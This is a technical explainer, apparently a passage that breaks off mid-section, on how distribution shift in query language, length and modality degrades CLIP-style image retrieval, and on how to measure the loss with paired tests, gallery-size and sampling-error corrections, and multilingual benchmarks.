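# Distribution shift in CLIP-style retrieval: multilingual, long and multimodal queries

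## How CLIP-style retrieval works and what the models were trained on

CLIP-style retrieval is a way to search a collection of images by describing the wanted image in words. It is named after CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training), a model that OpenAI released in January 2021. A CLIP-style model consists of two neural networks, one for images and one for text, trained to give an image and its caption similar vectors. A search finds the stored image vectors closest to the query's vector. *GRAPE* (Zhang, Zhuo and colleagues, 2026), a paper on query rewriting, describes industrial indexes that hold tens of billions of such vectors.

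Distribution shift is a mismatch between the data a model was trained on and the data it later receives. In image search, the mismatch is often in the query. CLIP-style models were trained mostly on single-sentence captions, and the earliest models almost entirely on English ones. But people also search in Swahili, paste in whole paragraphs, or supply a photograph of a chair and ask for the same chair in green. Accuracy can then fall even when the right image is in the collection and the model has encoded it well.

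### Two encoders and one loss

The image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and the text encoder turns a piece of text into an embedding with the same number of entries. Each embedding is divided by its Euclidean length, which places it on a sphere of radius 1. The cosine similarity of two embeddings (the cosine of the angle between them) is then their dot product, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. It ranges from −1 to 1. Neither encoder receives the other's input, so this number is the system's only measure of how well a text fits an image.

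Training works on batches of $N$ images with their captions. In the notation of Lavoie, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026), in *CLIP Is Shortsighted*, lightly adapted, the contrastive loss in one direction is

$$\mathcal{L}(u,v) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(u_i\cdot v_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(u_i\cdot v_j/\tau)}$$

where $u_i$ is the embedding of caption $i$, $v_i$ the embedding of its own image, and $\tau$ a positive number called the temperature. The full loss adds the same expression with images and captions exchanged. The fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the right image when it has to choose among all $N$. Suppose a caption scores 0.96 with its own image and 0.80 with the only other image in the batch. At $\tau = 1$ the right image gets a probability of 54%; at $\tau = 0.1$ it gets 83%. A low temperature magnifies small differences in similarity.

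The loss therefore falls as a caption scores higher with its own image relative to the other images in the batch. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding 0.2 to every score of one caption leaves that caption's term unchanged. *MetaCLIP 2* (Chuang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's CLIP used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each caption had one matching image and 32,767 wrong ones. Most of the wrong images show something else, so a caption that names the main object is often enough to pick out the right one.

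Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, proved that a loss of this kind splits into two terms as the number of wrong candidates grows without limit. The alignment term is smallest when matching items have identical embeddings, and the uniformity term is smallest when embeddings are spread evenly over the sphere. Their proof applies to a single encoder used for both members of each pair, so it is only a guide to how CLIP's two encoders behave.

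The later models SigLIP and SigLIP 2, both from Google, use a different loss. They classify every combination of image and text in the batch separately as a match or not, using logistic regression. Search works the same way as with CLIP.

### A search worked by hand

Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions or more, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. This example uses invented vectors, with a gallery (the set of images to search) of three pictures and two queries. Query A is in English, "a dog running on a beach", and the text encoder maps it to (0.96, −0.28). Query B is in Swahili, "baiskeli nyekundu" ("red bicycle"), and the encoder maps it to (0.96, 0.28).

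| Image in the gallery | Stored vector | Similarity to query A | Similarity to query B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog on a beach | (1, 0) | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Red bicycle | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.35 | 0.80 |
| Teapot | (0, 1) | −0.28 | 0.28 |

The system sorts each column from high to low. The dog comes first for query A, which is correct. It also comes first for query B, with the bicycle second, even though the bicycle's stored vector is correct. If the user had typed the English words and the encoder had placed them at (0.8, 0.6), the bicycle would have come first, with a score of 0.96 against 0.80 for the dog.

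An image's embedding does not depend on the query, so the operator can run the image encoder once over the whole gallery in advance and store the embeddings as an index. When someone searches, the system runs the text encoder on one short input and compares the resulting embedding with the stored ones using dot products.

Because of this asymmetry, repairs differ in whether they require a new index. Rewriting the query does not. A new text encoder can also work with the existing index if it is trained to match the stored image vectors. Changing the image encoder means recomputing every stored vector, which takes more computation for larger galleries. Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025) call SigLIP 2 "backward compatible" because it shares SigLIP's architecture, so users can swap in the new weights and tokenizer. The term can mislead, because an index built with SigLIP's weights does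 not match queries encoded with SigLIP 2's. Some designs give up the asymmetry. FLAIR, a model for long captions, pools each image's features differently for each text, and Lavoie and colleagues object that it scales poorly for this reason.

The usual score for a search system is Recall@K, or R@K, the share of queries whose correct image is among the first $K$ results:

$$\text{R@}K = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\mathbf{1}[r_q \le K]$$

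Here $Q$ is the set of test queries, $r_q$ is the rank of the correct image for query $q$, and the bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. In the toy search, R@1 is 50% and R@2 is 100%.

Recall depends on the size of the gallery and the direction of search, so published figures that differ in either are not directly comparable. Random ordering gives an R@10 of 1% with 1,000 images and 0.001% with a million. MetaCLIP 2's headline R@1 of 64.3% on XM3600, a benchmark with captions in 36 languages, is for finding the caption that belongs to an image. Chuang and colleagues report 51.5% for finding the image that belongs to a caption, which is what an image search does.

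### The captions behind the models

CLIP's training text came largely from the web, and much of it is alt-text, the description that a page's author attaches to an image. OpenAI collected 400 million image-text pairs but published only an outline of how it selected them. Meta later turned that outline into an explicit algorithm called MetaCLIP. According to Chuang and colleagues, the algorithm starts from a list of 500,000 concepts taken from the English WordNet (a dictionary database) and the English Wikipedia. It keeps captions that contain a concept from the list, then removes some of the captions for the most common concepts, such as "cat", so that they don't dominate the data.

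An English filter removed captions in other languages. When the Meta team later identified the language of the alt-texts it had gathered, only about 44% were English. In its *Model Card* for CLIP, OpenAI advises limiting the model to English because it had not purposefully trained or evaluated CLIP on any other language. OpenAI also advises against using CLIP for image search without thorough testing in the intended domain.

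The captions were short as well. Text encoders accept a fixed maximum number of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. CLIP's limit is 77, which Lavoie and colleagues put at about three or four sentences. Typical captions are much shorter, averaging 13.5 tokens in COCO and 15.8 in Flickr30k, two standard sets of captioned photographs. The detailed descriptions in DOCCI, a set built for long captions, average 141.5. Lavoie and colleagues find that single-sentence captions dominate the training data of CLIP, its open reproduction OpenCLIP, SigLIP and SigLIP 2. The later token positions therefore received little training, and the models can use less text than their formal limits allow.

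SigLIP 2 and MetaCLIP 2, both from 2025, are now the usual reference points for multilingual work. SigLIP 2 was trained on a Google collection of 10 billion images and 12 billion alt-texts in 109 languages. MetaCLIP 2 extended Meta's curation algorithm beyond English. It uses a separate list of concepts for each language, built from Wikipedia text in 329 languages and WordNets in 31, and a separate threshold for each language to thin out common concepts.

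| Model | Languages | English share of training pairs | Token limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (2021) | English | nearly all | 77 |
| SigLIP 2 (2025) | 109 | 90% (by source page) | 64 |
| MetaCLIP 2 (2025) | 329 in its Wikipedia word lists | about 44% | 77 |

The language counts make both newer models look more multilingual than they are. English pages supply 90% of SigLIP 2's pairs, so the other 108 languages average less than 0.1% each, and the rarer ones get far less. MetaCLIP 2's figure of 329 is the number of languages for which Meta had text to build lists from, and it doesn't measure how well the model reads them. *Where Do Multilingual Vision-Language Encoders Fail on Low-Resource Languages?* (Han, Moon and colleagues, 2026) found that, on both models, R@1 in languages such as Swahili and Telugu is more than 30 percentage points lower than in English, French and German. Neither model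 accepts text longer than CLIP's 77 tokens, and SigLIP 2's limit is lower.

Generalist embedding models are a newer alternative to CLIP-style models. They are large vision-language models trained to turn text, images or both together into one vector for retrieval. They can accept longer inputs and inputs that mix text and images, but their vectors can't be compared with those in an index built with a CLIP-style model.

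### What counts as query shift

Write $P_{\text{train}}(t)$ for the distribution of texts in the training data and $P_{\text{query}}(q)$ for the distribution of queries that a system receives. Query shift is the condition

$$P_{\text{query}} \neq P_{\text{train}}$$

Strictly speaking, every deployed CLIP-style retrieval system faces distribution shift, because no group of users writes queries exactly like alt-text. The shift is a problem to the extent that it lowers the ranking of correct images.

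Zhang and colleagues distinguish three main forms. A shift in language means queries in languages that are rare or absent in the training text. A shift in length means queries that are much longer than the training captions or phrased in a more complex way. A shift in modality means queries that combine a reference image with a text describing how the wanted image differs from it (composed queries). This third form differs in kind from the others because a CLIP-style model has one encoder for images and one for text, but none for the two together. Its training therefore contains no composed inputs, and someone has to decide how to turn such a query into a single vector. Swahili captions, by comparison, are scarce in the training data of MetaCLIP 2 but do exist. The forms can also occur together, as when a user pastes a paragraph of Telugu, which shifts both language and length.

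For practical purposes, unfamiliar images in the gallery need to be distinguished from unfamiliar queries. *Toward Robust and Harmonious Adaptation for Cross-modal Retrieval* (Li, Yang and Peng, 2025) defines query shift as a stream of queries from a target domain whose data follow a different distribution from the training data. Those target data include the gallery, so the definition does not separate the two problems. If a hospital searches X-rays with short English sentences, the queries are ordinary in language and length, but the images are of a kind that was rare in training. If a family searches its holiday photographs in Telugu, the images are ordinary, but the query language was rare in training. Better queries can help the family a good deal, but they can do little for the hospital if the image encoder gives most X-rays nearly the same vector.

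### Two measures of the embedding space

Researchers often explain the damage from query shift through the geometry of the embeddings. The first measure they use is the modality gap, the distance between the average text embedding and the average image embedding:

$$\Delta = \left\lVert \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} z^{\text{text}}_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} z^{\text{image}}_j \right\rVert$$

with $M$ texts and $N$ images. One might expect training to close this gap, but it does not. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, traced it to two causes. Each encoder, before any training, maps its inputs into a narrow cone, and the two cones lie apart; the contrastive loss then keeps them apart, at a distance that depends on the temperature.

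The second measure is uniformity, how widely the embeddings of different queries are spread out. Wang and Isola's formula is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{uniform}} = \log\, \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\left[e^{-t\lVert f(x)-f(y)\rVert^2}\right]$$

where $x$ and $y$ are two inputs picked at random, $f$ is the encoder and $t$ a positive constant. Lower values mean a more even spread.

*Test-time Adaptation for Cross-modal Retrieval with Query Shift* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reports that query shift makes the queries bunch together and move away from the gallery, which worsens both measures. The same happens in the toy search. When the bicycle query changes from English to Swahili, the gap between the average query and the average image rises from 0.56 to 0.74, and the uniformity loss for the pair of queries (with $t = 2$) rises from −1.6 to −0.63.

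Closing the gap would not necessarily repair the ranking. If every text embedding moves by the same vector $c$, the score of image $i$ changes by $c\cdot z_i$. When that product is the same for all images, their order does not change, however wide the gap becomes. (Normalising again divides all of a query's scores by the same number, which also preserves the order.) The evidence on real models is mixed. Liang and colleagues found that changing the gap had a significant effect on classification accuracy, but *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* (2026) reports that recent work mostly finds a weak effect on downstream performance at best, and that model size and embedding size matter more. *Closing the Modality Gap Aligns Group-Wise Semantics* (2026) points out that a gap of zero does not guarantee that each text lies near its own image. Good uniformity does not guarantee good retrieval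 either, because an encoder that scattered queries over the sphere at random would have almost perfect uniformity and retrieve nothing useful.

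## Testing whether the query is what makes retrieval fail

A failed search can have several causes, and a system's average recall does not separate them. The toy search for the red bicycle isolated one cause by changing only the language of the query. An operator can run the same comparison on a few hundred real queries:

1. Choose one gallery and keep its index and its list of correct images unchanged throughout.
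2. Write each information need twice: once in the shifted form, such as a Telugu sentence or a pasted paragraph, and once in the familiar form, a short English caption like those in the training data.
3. Encode both versions with the same text encoder and note the rank of the correct image for each.
4. Compare the two ranks query by query.

The familiar form of a composed query is a caption of the wanted image. For a photograph of a chair with the text "the same in green", it would be "a green wooden chair". Each pair then falls into one of four groups, where "found" means the correct image is among the first $K$ results.

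| | Shifted form: found | Shifted form: missed |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar form: found** | No problem | Query shift; a rewrite or a new text encoder may help |
| **Familiar form: missed** | The caption probably left out a useful detail | Suspect the image encoder, the gallery or the labels |

The two versions of the query have to carry the same information, or the test measures detail instead of shift. *Whispers from the Neighbors* (Vo, Shoer and Penamakuri, 2026) shows how large the effect of detail can be. Flickr30k has five ordinary English captions for each photograph. SigLIP's R@1 was 84.0% with the longest caption of each photograph, averaging 18.1 words, and 64.4% with the shortest, averaging 7.9 words. A tester who pairs detailed Telugu queries with terse English ones could therefore miss a real language problem.

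### When the familiar form fails too

If the short English caption and two or three other sensible wordings all miss, the problem is most likely in the image encoder or the gallery, and rewriting the query won't fix it. In *Highlighting What Matters* (2025), for example, queries ask for images by attribute, such as the time of day or the number of people, and begin with phrases like "Find me an everyday image that". Changing the opening to the CLIP-style "A photo that" left the average R@1 of a large CLIP model almost unchanged, at 33.8% against 33.7%. R@1 stayed below 9% in five of the eight categories with either wording.

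Gallery images can make retrieval fail even when the image encoder works well on other pictures. *Beyond Resolution* (2026), a study of searching for a particular object with a photograph of it, kept the queries unchanged and zoomed in on the object in the gallery images. R@1 rose from 0.55 to 0.75, which suggests that the object had been too small in the stored images. An operator could not use this method as a fix, because it relied on knowing where the object was in the correct images. The other images received a plain centre crop, and this unequal treatment may have inflated the gain.

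### An ideal query as a reference point

The familiar form also gives a scale for judging repairs. If a person writes the best short English query they can for each need, its recall is an upper reference point, and the share of the loss that a rewriting system recovers is

$$\frac{R_{\text{rewrite}} - R_{\text{shifted}}}{R_{\text{ideal}} - R_{\text{shifted}}}$$

Suppose a rewriter raises recall from 30% to 42%. If the ideal query reaches 45%, the rewriter has recovered 80% of the loss, and better wording can add little more. If the ideal query reaches 80%, the rewriter has recovered only 24% of the loss.

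A reference query depends on what its writer can see. Someone who looks at the target image can add details that the user never supplied and that no faithful rewrite could recover. Someone who sees only the shifted query can at best translate or summarize it well. Both are worth collecting, because queries written with the image in view test what the index can find, while those written without it test how much rewriting can help. *Exploiting CLIP-based Multi-modal Approach for Artwork Classification and Retrieval* (2023) uses a reference of the first kind. Its system predicts an artwork's class and searches with the class name as text. A comparison run searches with the true class name instead, which separates classification errors from retrieval errors.

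Neither reference is a strict maximum, since software that tries many wordings against the index may find one that retrieves better than the person's. Still, a result without such a reference is hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues compare GRAPE, their trained query rewriter, with unaltered queries and other machine rewrites, but their listed baselines include no human-written English queries.

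### Gallery size

Adding images to a gallery can push the correct image down the ranking but never up. Let $p$ be the chance that a randomly chosen wrong image outscores the correct one for a given query. In a gallery of $N$ images the expected rank of the correct image is

$$1 + (N-1)\,p$$

If each wrong image has a probability $p$ = 0.5% of scoring above the correct one, the correct image's expected rank is about 3 in a gallery of 456 images, 19 in one of 3,600 and 109 in one of 21,552. So the same query with the same encoders would usually succeed at R@10 in the smallest gallery and usually fail in the largest.

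Measured recall falls in the same way. Chun, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *ECCV Caption*, give scores for the smallest CLIP model they tested on COCO, averaged over both search directions: R@1 is 59.5% with 1,000 images and 40.3% with 5,000. The fall can also differ between models. Stone, Soltau and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Visual Composition through Improved Semantic Guidance*, searched DOCCI, the set of long descriptions, first with 5,000 images and then with all of its roughly 15,000. CLIP dropped from 58.4% to 46.2%, while CoCa, a related model, dropped from 59.1% to 53.2%. A gap of 0.7 points between the two models became 7 points. (The larger run also had more queries, so gallery size may not explain all of the change.)

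This matters for GRAPE because its validation sets are small. The table compares them with two larger galleries for the same benchmarks, the full XM3600 and the CIRR gallery used in an audit of composed-query benchmarks, *Do Composed Image Retrieval Benchmarks Require Multimodal Composition?* (Attimonelli, De Bellis et al., 2026).

| Gallery | Type of query | Images | Queries | R@10 of a random ordering |
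|---|---|---|---|---|
| XM3600, GRAPE | 36 languages | 456 | 33,218 | 2.19% |
| Wikipedia, GRAPE | Long English text | 693 | 693 | 1.44% |
| CIRR, GRAPE | Image plus text | 723 | 834 | 1.38% |
| Flickr30k-CN, GRAPE | Chinese | 1,000 | 5,000 | 1.00% |
| CVLUE, GRAPE | Chinese | 3,116 | 15,580 | 0.32% |
| XM3600, full set | 36 languages | 3,600 | – | 0.28% |
| CIRR, 2026 audit | Image plus text | 21,552 | 4,170 | 0.05% |

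Zhang and colleagues give their figures as counts of validation images. They do not say outright that each set was the whole gallery, but that is the natural reading, and it is consistent with the label "1k" for Flickr30k-CN in their results.

If that reading is right, GRAPE's XM3600 scores cannot be compared with scores on the full 3,600 images, and its CIRR scores cannot be compared with those in the audit, where the gallery is 30 times larger. Scores on GRAPE's own benchmarks cannot safely be compared with each other either. Higher recall on Wikipedia than on CVLUE would not show that long queries are easier than Chinese ones, because the CVLUE gallery is more than four times as large.

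Comparisons between methods on one gallery remain valid, though the size of a gain may not carry over to a larger collection. *Close the Loop on the Retrievability Gap* (2026) expanded a gallery of 980 satellite image tiles to the scale of an archive. Every method's score fell, but the order of the methods stayed the same, and the best method's lead in mean average precision shrank only from 0.07 to 0.06.

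### Sampling error

A recall figure is also an estimate from a limited number of queries. If a share $p$ of $n$ independent queries succeeds, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

GRAPE's R@1 on Wikipedia is 43.7% with 693 queries. The standard error is $\sqrt{0.437 \times 0.563 / 693}$, or 1.9 percentage points, so a 95% interval runs from about 40% to 47%. A second decimal place in such a result is noise, and so is a one-point lead over another method tested on different queries.

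When two scores are independent, the squared standard error of their difference is the sum of their squared standard errors. If two methods score 35.7% and 30.7% on 834 queries each, the number in GRAPE's CIRR set, their standard errors are 1.66 and 1.60 points, and the standard error of the five-point difference is 2.3 points. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.5 to 9.5 points. The first method is probably better, but the interval is too wide to tell whether the advantage is large enough to matter.

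This calculation wastes information if both methods ran on the same queries. Many queries are easy for both methods or hopeless for both, and these say nothing about the difference. A paired test uses only the queries whose outcome changes. If $b$ queries succeed only with the first method and $c$ only with the second, the difference is $(b-c)/n$ and its standard error is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

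A five-point lead on 834 queries means $b$ exceeds $c$ by 42. If 62 queries improve and 20 get worse, the standard error is 1.1 points, less than half the unpaired figure. If 142 improve and 100 get worse, it is 1.9 points. If the two methods succeed independently, about 371 queries change and the standard error is 2.3 points, the same as the unpaired figure. If a paper reports only the two averages, its readers can only use the unpaired figure. The same formula applies to the familiar and shifted forms of a query, with $b$ and $c$ taken from the two mixed cells of the four-way table.

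Vo and colleagues report that adding the captions stored with each image to the evidence for a match changed 1,069 of 12,500 COCO queries from wrong to right and 392 from right to wrong. This is a gain of 5.4 points, with a standard error of 0.3 points when the results are paired by query and 0.6 when they are not.

Both of those standard errors are too small because COCO has five captions per image, and captions of the same image tend to succeed or fail together. Vo and colleagues therefore use a bootstrap over whole images. They draw images at random with replacement, keep all of each image's captions, recompute the difference, and repeat this 1,000 times to see how much the difference varies. In simulated data where an image's captions always succeeded or failed together, the intervals were more than twice as wide as those from drawing captions separately.

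The problem could be far worse for GRAPE's XM3600 set, which has 33,218 queries but only 456 images, or about 73 queries per image. At a recall of 50%, the simple formula gives a standard error of 0.3 points. If all the queries for an image succeeded or failed together, the standard error would be 2.3 points. The true value lies between the two, and estimating it requires a bootstrap over images.

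### Correct images without a label

Most image search benchmarks mark one image as correct for each caption, although a caption like "a man playing tennis" fits many photographs. Chun and colleagues had people check the matches that five retrieval models returned for 1,332 COCO captions, and the average number of correct images per caption rose from 1 to 8.5.

R@1 can count good results as errors. Stone and colleagues showed three raters 500 of their model's searches that were scored as failures on COCO. In 70.2% of them, at least two raters judged the top image an acceptable match. The model's official R@1 was 56.3%, but counting such matches as correct suggests that about 87% of its searches put a suitable image first.

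Unlabelled matches lower some scores more than others, so they also affect comparisons. When a rewrite retrieves an equally suitable tennis player instead of the labelled one, the paired test counts a loss. Vague queries have more unlabelled matches than specific ones, so a benchmark may understate how well a general rewrite satisfies the user's request. Attimonelli and colleagues found that excessive breadth was the most common fault among the composed queries they checked by hand. Merging datasets to enlarge a gallery adds more unlabelled matches. *EFSA* (2024) notes that some Flickr photographs also fit COCO queries.

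A remedy that takes little work is to check by hand only the queries whose outcome changed, without telling the judges which method returned which image. *Close the Loop on the Retrievability Gap* goes further and pools the top 20 results of every method for labelling. In that study, the best method led by 0.06 both with and without the new labels.

Once most of the correct images have labels, mean average precision makes better use of them than recall. Chun and colleagues recommend a version called mAP@R. For a query with $R$ correct images it is

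$$\frac{1}{R}\sum_{i=1}^{R} P(i)\,\text{rel}(i)$$

where $\text{rel}(i)$ is 1 if result $i$ is correct and 0 if not, and $P(i)$ is the share of correct images among the first $i$ results. The benchmark score is the average over queries. Take a query with eight correct images. A list with only the first result wrong gets an R@1 of 0 and an mAP@R of 66%; a list with only the first result right gets 100% and 12.5%. In a study with 3,200 pairwise judgements, people strongly preferred the first list.

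The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. In Chun and colleagues' results, a large CLIP model scores higher than PCME, a smaller model trained on COCO, on R@1 over 5,000 images (46.4% to 38.0%), but lower on mAP@R (28.0% to 37.1%). PCME and a smaller version of CLIP were among the five models that proposed matches for labelling, and Chun and colleagues warn that the choice of these models can shift the rankings.

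With a single labelled image, mAP@R is identical to R@1, so using mAP@R cannot make up for missing labels. Normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG) is more informative in that case. It gives each correct result less credit the further down the ranking it appears, then divides the total by the best possible total. For one correct image at rank $r$ it equals $1/\log_2(r+1)$: 1 at rank 1, 0.63 at rank 2 and 0.29 at rank 10. R@1 and R@10 remain the natural choice when the user wants one particular picture, and mAP@R suits a user who wants all the matching ones. nDCG also allows grades of relevance, so it suits cases where a partial match still has some value.

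### MIEB as a broad benchmark

A paired test covers one gallery and one model. The Massive Image Embedding Benchmark (*MIEB*; Xiao, Chung and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison for choosing which models to test. It covers 50 models on 130 tasks in 38 languages. The tasks fall into eight categories, including retrieval, classification, clustering and document reading, and no model was best in all eight. The main measure for retrieval is nDCG over the first ten results.

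On the multilingual retrieval task XM3600, the generalist embedding model E5-V scored 74.8, the multilingual version of SigLIP scored 65.6, and the best OpenCLIP model scored 20.5. Xiao and colleagues conclude that good multilingual retrieval depends on a strong text encoder trained across many languages. But on the benchmark's main set of 45 retrieval tasks, E5-V averaged 34.0, below the largest OpenCLIP model's 41.5.

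CLIP-style models also did poorly on interleaved retrieval, in which a query or a stored item mixes images and text. For these models, Xiao and colleagues added the image vector to the text vector. The low scores reflect this crude method as well as the encoders, and a better way of combining the vectors might raise the scores without changing the models. Xiao and colleagues name neither SigLIP 2 nor MetaCLIP 2 among the CLIP-style models, so an operator choosing between those two will need other results.

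## Queries in languages that are rare in the training data

Both MetaCLIP 2 and SigLIP 2 lose much of their accuracy on text in languages with few captions on the web. Han and colleagues measured the loss in six languages they class as high-resource (English, French, German, Spanish, Chinese and Korean) and five they class as low-resource (Bengali, Filipino, Hindi, Swahili and Telugu). The labels refer to a language's share of web image-text data. Hindi has hundreds of millions of speakers but supplies less than 0.3% of one very large Google collection.

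The table gives the average R@1 for each group, with 1,000 images per benchmark. People wrote the XM3600 captions in each language, whereas the Flickr30k-200 captions are translations from English.

| Model and benchmark | Finding the caption: high-resource | Finding the caption: low-resource | Finding the image: high-resource | Finding the image: low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaCLIP 2, XM3600 | 78.1% | 44.1% | 75.3% | 37.5% |
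| SigLIP 2, XM3600 | 63.3% | 21.7% | 62.4% | 16.7% |
| MetaCLIP 2, Flickr30k-200 | 78.3% | 60.4% | 77.5% | 56.4% |
| SigLIP 2, Flickr30k-200 | 63.7% | 25.3% | 63.4% | 20.9% |

On XM3600, the gap for finding captions is 34 points with MetaCLIP 2 and 42 with SigLIP 2, and it is about four points wider for finding images. Results also vary widely within each group. MetaCLIP 2 finds the right image for 53.2% of Bengali captions but only 18.2% of Swahili ones, and SigLIP 2 finds it for 2.2% of Telugu captions.

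SigLIP 2's German score on XM3600 looks wrong. Its R@1 for finding German captions is 33.7%, about half its score in English, although German is common on the web. mSigLIP, an older and smaller Google model, reaches 86.3% in German on the same test, and SigLIP 2 itself does exactly as well in German as in English on a different benchmark described below. The low score therefore probably comes from a fault in how the text reached the model, not a real weakness in German. Capital letters are one possible cause, since SigLIP 2 is designed for lower-case text and German capitalises every noun, but Han and colleagues do not test this. Without German, SigLIP 2's high-resource average would be 69.2%. mSigLIP also beats SigLIP 2 in the low-resource group, at 32.4% against 21.7%. Given the suspected fault, an operator should rerun SigLIP 2 before rejecting it on these numbers.

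### Native and translated captions

| Benchmark | Languages | Images | Origin of the captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| XM3600 | 36 | 3,600 | Written by people in each language |
| Flickr30k-200 | 200 | 1,000 | Translated from English Flickr30k captions |
| XTD-200 | 200 | 1,000 | Translated from English COCO captions |
| Flickr30k-CN | Chinese | 1,000 | Test captions translated from English by people |
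| CVLUE | Chinese | 3,116 in GRAPE's validation set | Written in Chinese, for images chosen by Chinese speakers |
| MultiInpaintCOCO | 14 | 953 pairs | Machine-translated, then corrected by native speakers |

By most accounts, Flickr30k-200 and XTD-200 are machine-translated, although Han and colleagues describe Flickr30k-200 as professionally translated. A bad translation lowers the score of a good encoder, so anyone who relies on either set for a rare language should have a speaker of that language check a sample.

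Zhang and colleagues test GRAPE on two Chinese sets, but the results are weak evidence about languages such as Swahili. Chinese is rare in the original CLIP's training data, but MetaCLIP 2 finds the right Chinese caption for 74.6% of images on XM3600, a higher share than in English.

*MultiInpaintCOCO* (Manea, Libovický and Rösch, 2026) tests whether a model can distinguish small details, rather than search a gallery. It starts from an English dataset in which an image generator had replaced one object in a COCO photograph. For example, a man feeding an elephant over a fence becomes a man feeding a giraffe, and the caption changes to match. The researchers checked all 1,260 examples by hand, kept 953, and had the captions translated into 13 more languages. Their main measure, strict accuracy, counts an example as correct only if the model picks the right caption for each image and the right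 image for each caption. For a CLIP-style model, both correct pairings must score higher than both wrong ones, which would happen one time in six with random scores.

Translated benchmarks use the same caption content in every language, which makes languages easier to compare. But translations tend to keep the English sentence structure and the details an English speaker chose to mention. Hindi speakers may describe a picture differently, and their queries will resemble captions written by other Hindi speakers more closely than translated ones.

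Accuracy can differ greatly between translated and native captions. On Flickr30k-200, which uses translations, MetaCLIP 2 finds the right Hindi caption for 75.7% of images, higher than in Chinese (70.7%) or Korean (67.5%). On XM3600, which uses native captions, Hindi falls to 49.4%, while Chinese and Korean rise to about 75%. An operator who tested only on translations would conclude that Hindi needed no special treatment. Part of this difference may come from the photographs, which are not the same in the two benchmarks. SigLIP 2 is also much less accurate in Hindi on native captions, but its average gap between the two groups of languages is nearly as wide on translations.

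### Why English scores below French

When captions are written natively in each language, differences in scores between languages can reflect the captions as well as the model. On XM3600, MetaCLIP 2 scores 69.4% in English, 84.4% in French and 86.5% in German, although English supplies far more of its training data. On Flickr30k-200, the same model scores 86.3% in English, 82.2% in French and 80.9% in German, so a general weakness in English can't explain the XM3600 result. The likely reason is that the French and German captions in XM3600 are more specific. A caption like "a narrow street with a red tram and a bakery" may fit only one photograph, which makes the correct image easier to retrieve than if the caption were "a street".

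Han and colleagues do not explain the reversal, but another of their experiments supports this reading. They averaged the embeddings of each image's six high-resource captions and used the average as the query. On XM3600, where six people described each image independently and mentioned different details, this raised R@1 from 78.1% to 95.5%. On Flickr30k-200, where the six captions are versions of one English sentence and repeat the same details, the average reached only 83.9%, less than English alone.

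XM3600 scores for different languages depend on the captions as well as on how well the model handles each language. If the Swahili captions are vaguer than the French ones, that explains part of the gap between the two scores. XM3600 is therefore safer for comparing two models, or two fixes, within one language. To measure how much of the Swahili loss is due to language, an operator can have people translate the Swahili captions into English and run the paired test on both versions.

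### Erasing the language signal

Han and colleagues then looked for the part of the text encoder that mishandles low-resource captions. They first tested whether each embedding carries a strong marker of its language that crowds out the meaning. The embeddings do carry a strong language marker, since a linear classifier given only the final text embedding identifies the correct language out of 13 more than 99% of the time.

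They removed the marker with LEACE, a method that changes the embeddings as little as possible while leaving nothing a linear classifier can use. The classifier's accuracy fell to 3–5%, below the 7.7% expected from guessing, but retrieval barely changed. Low-resource R@1 went from 44.1% to 43.0% with MetaCLIP 2 and from 21.7% to 21.6% with SigLIP 2. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions, which gave 43.6% and 21.8%. A second method, which erased up to 128 directions, also changed low-resource R@1 by no more than 1.5 points.

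Simple arithmetic predicts much of this result. Suppose that every Swahili caption has the same vector $c$ added to its embedding. For an image $v$ and two Swahili captions $t_1$ and $t_2$, the difference in score is

$$(t_1+c)\cdot v-(t_2+c)\cdot v=(t_1-t_2)\cdot v$$

The marker cancels when Swahili captions are compared with each other, so removing it cannot change which one ranks first, apart from small effects of normalisation. The erasure scores all measure caption retrieval. In image search, a shift shared by all the queries can still favour some images over others. The experiment therefore rules out a linear marker as the cause of the gap in caption retrieval, but a marker could still contribute to the gap in image search.

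It is also unclear whether a non-linear marker of language in the embeddings harms retrieval. Han and colleagues trained a small neural network to remove such a marker, but a new classifier could still identify the language in 65–98% of cases, and retrieval got worse. This result doesn't answer the question, because the network damaged the embeddings without removing the marker.

Captions in some languages also lie too close together in the embedding space, a defect that erasure does not repair. In MetaCLIP 2, the average cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity) between two Swahili captions is 0.38, compared with 0.58 in English and 0.71 in German. Such poor uniformity often accompanies query shift. These distances match recall only roughly, since the Chinese captions, at 0.56, are slightly closer together than the English ones but have higher recall.

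### Substituting an English hidden state

The next experiment looks inside the encoder. MetaCLIP 2's text encoder has 24 blocks, which process a caption one after another. Each token has a vector called its hidden state, and every block updates it using information from other tokens. The caption's embedding comes from the hidden state of one token, the end-of-sequence token (EOS), after the last block. Han and colleagues compared what happens at that token in different languages:

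1. They ran the English caption of an image through the first 21 blocks and saved the EOS state.
2. They ran the Swahili caption of the same image through the same 21 blocks.
3. They replaced the Swahili EOS state with the English one and left the states of all the other Swahili tokens alone.
4. They ran the remaining three blocks and compared the resulting embedding with the images as usual.

R@1 for Swahili rose from 22.1% to 69.1%, almost the same as the 69.4% for ordinary English captions. The table shows the averages for the five low-resource languages, together with two of the controls.

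| What replaces the EOS state, three blocks before the output | MetaCLIP 2 | SigLIP 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44.1% | 21.7% |
| State from the English caption of the same image | 73.4% | 66.6% |
| State from an unrelated English caption | 7.7% | 5.2% |

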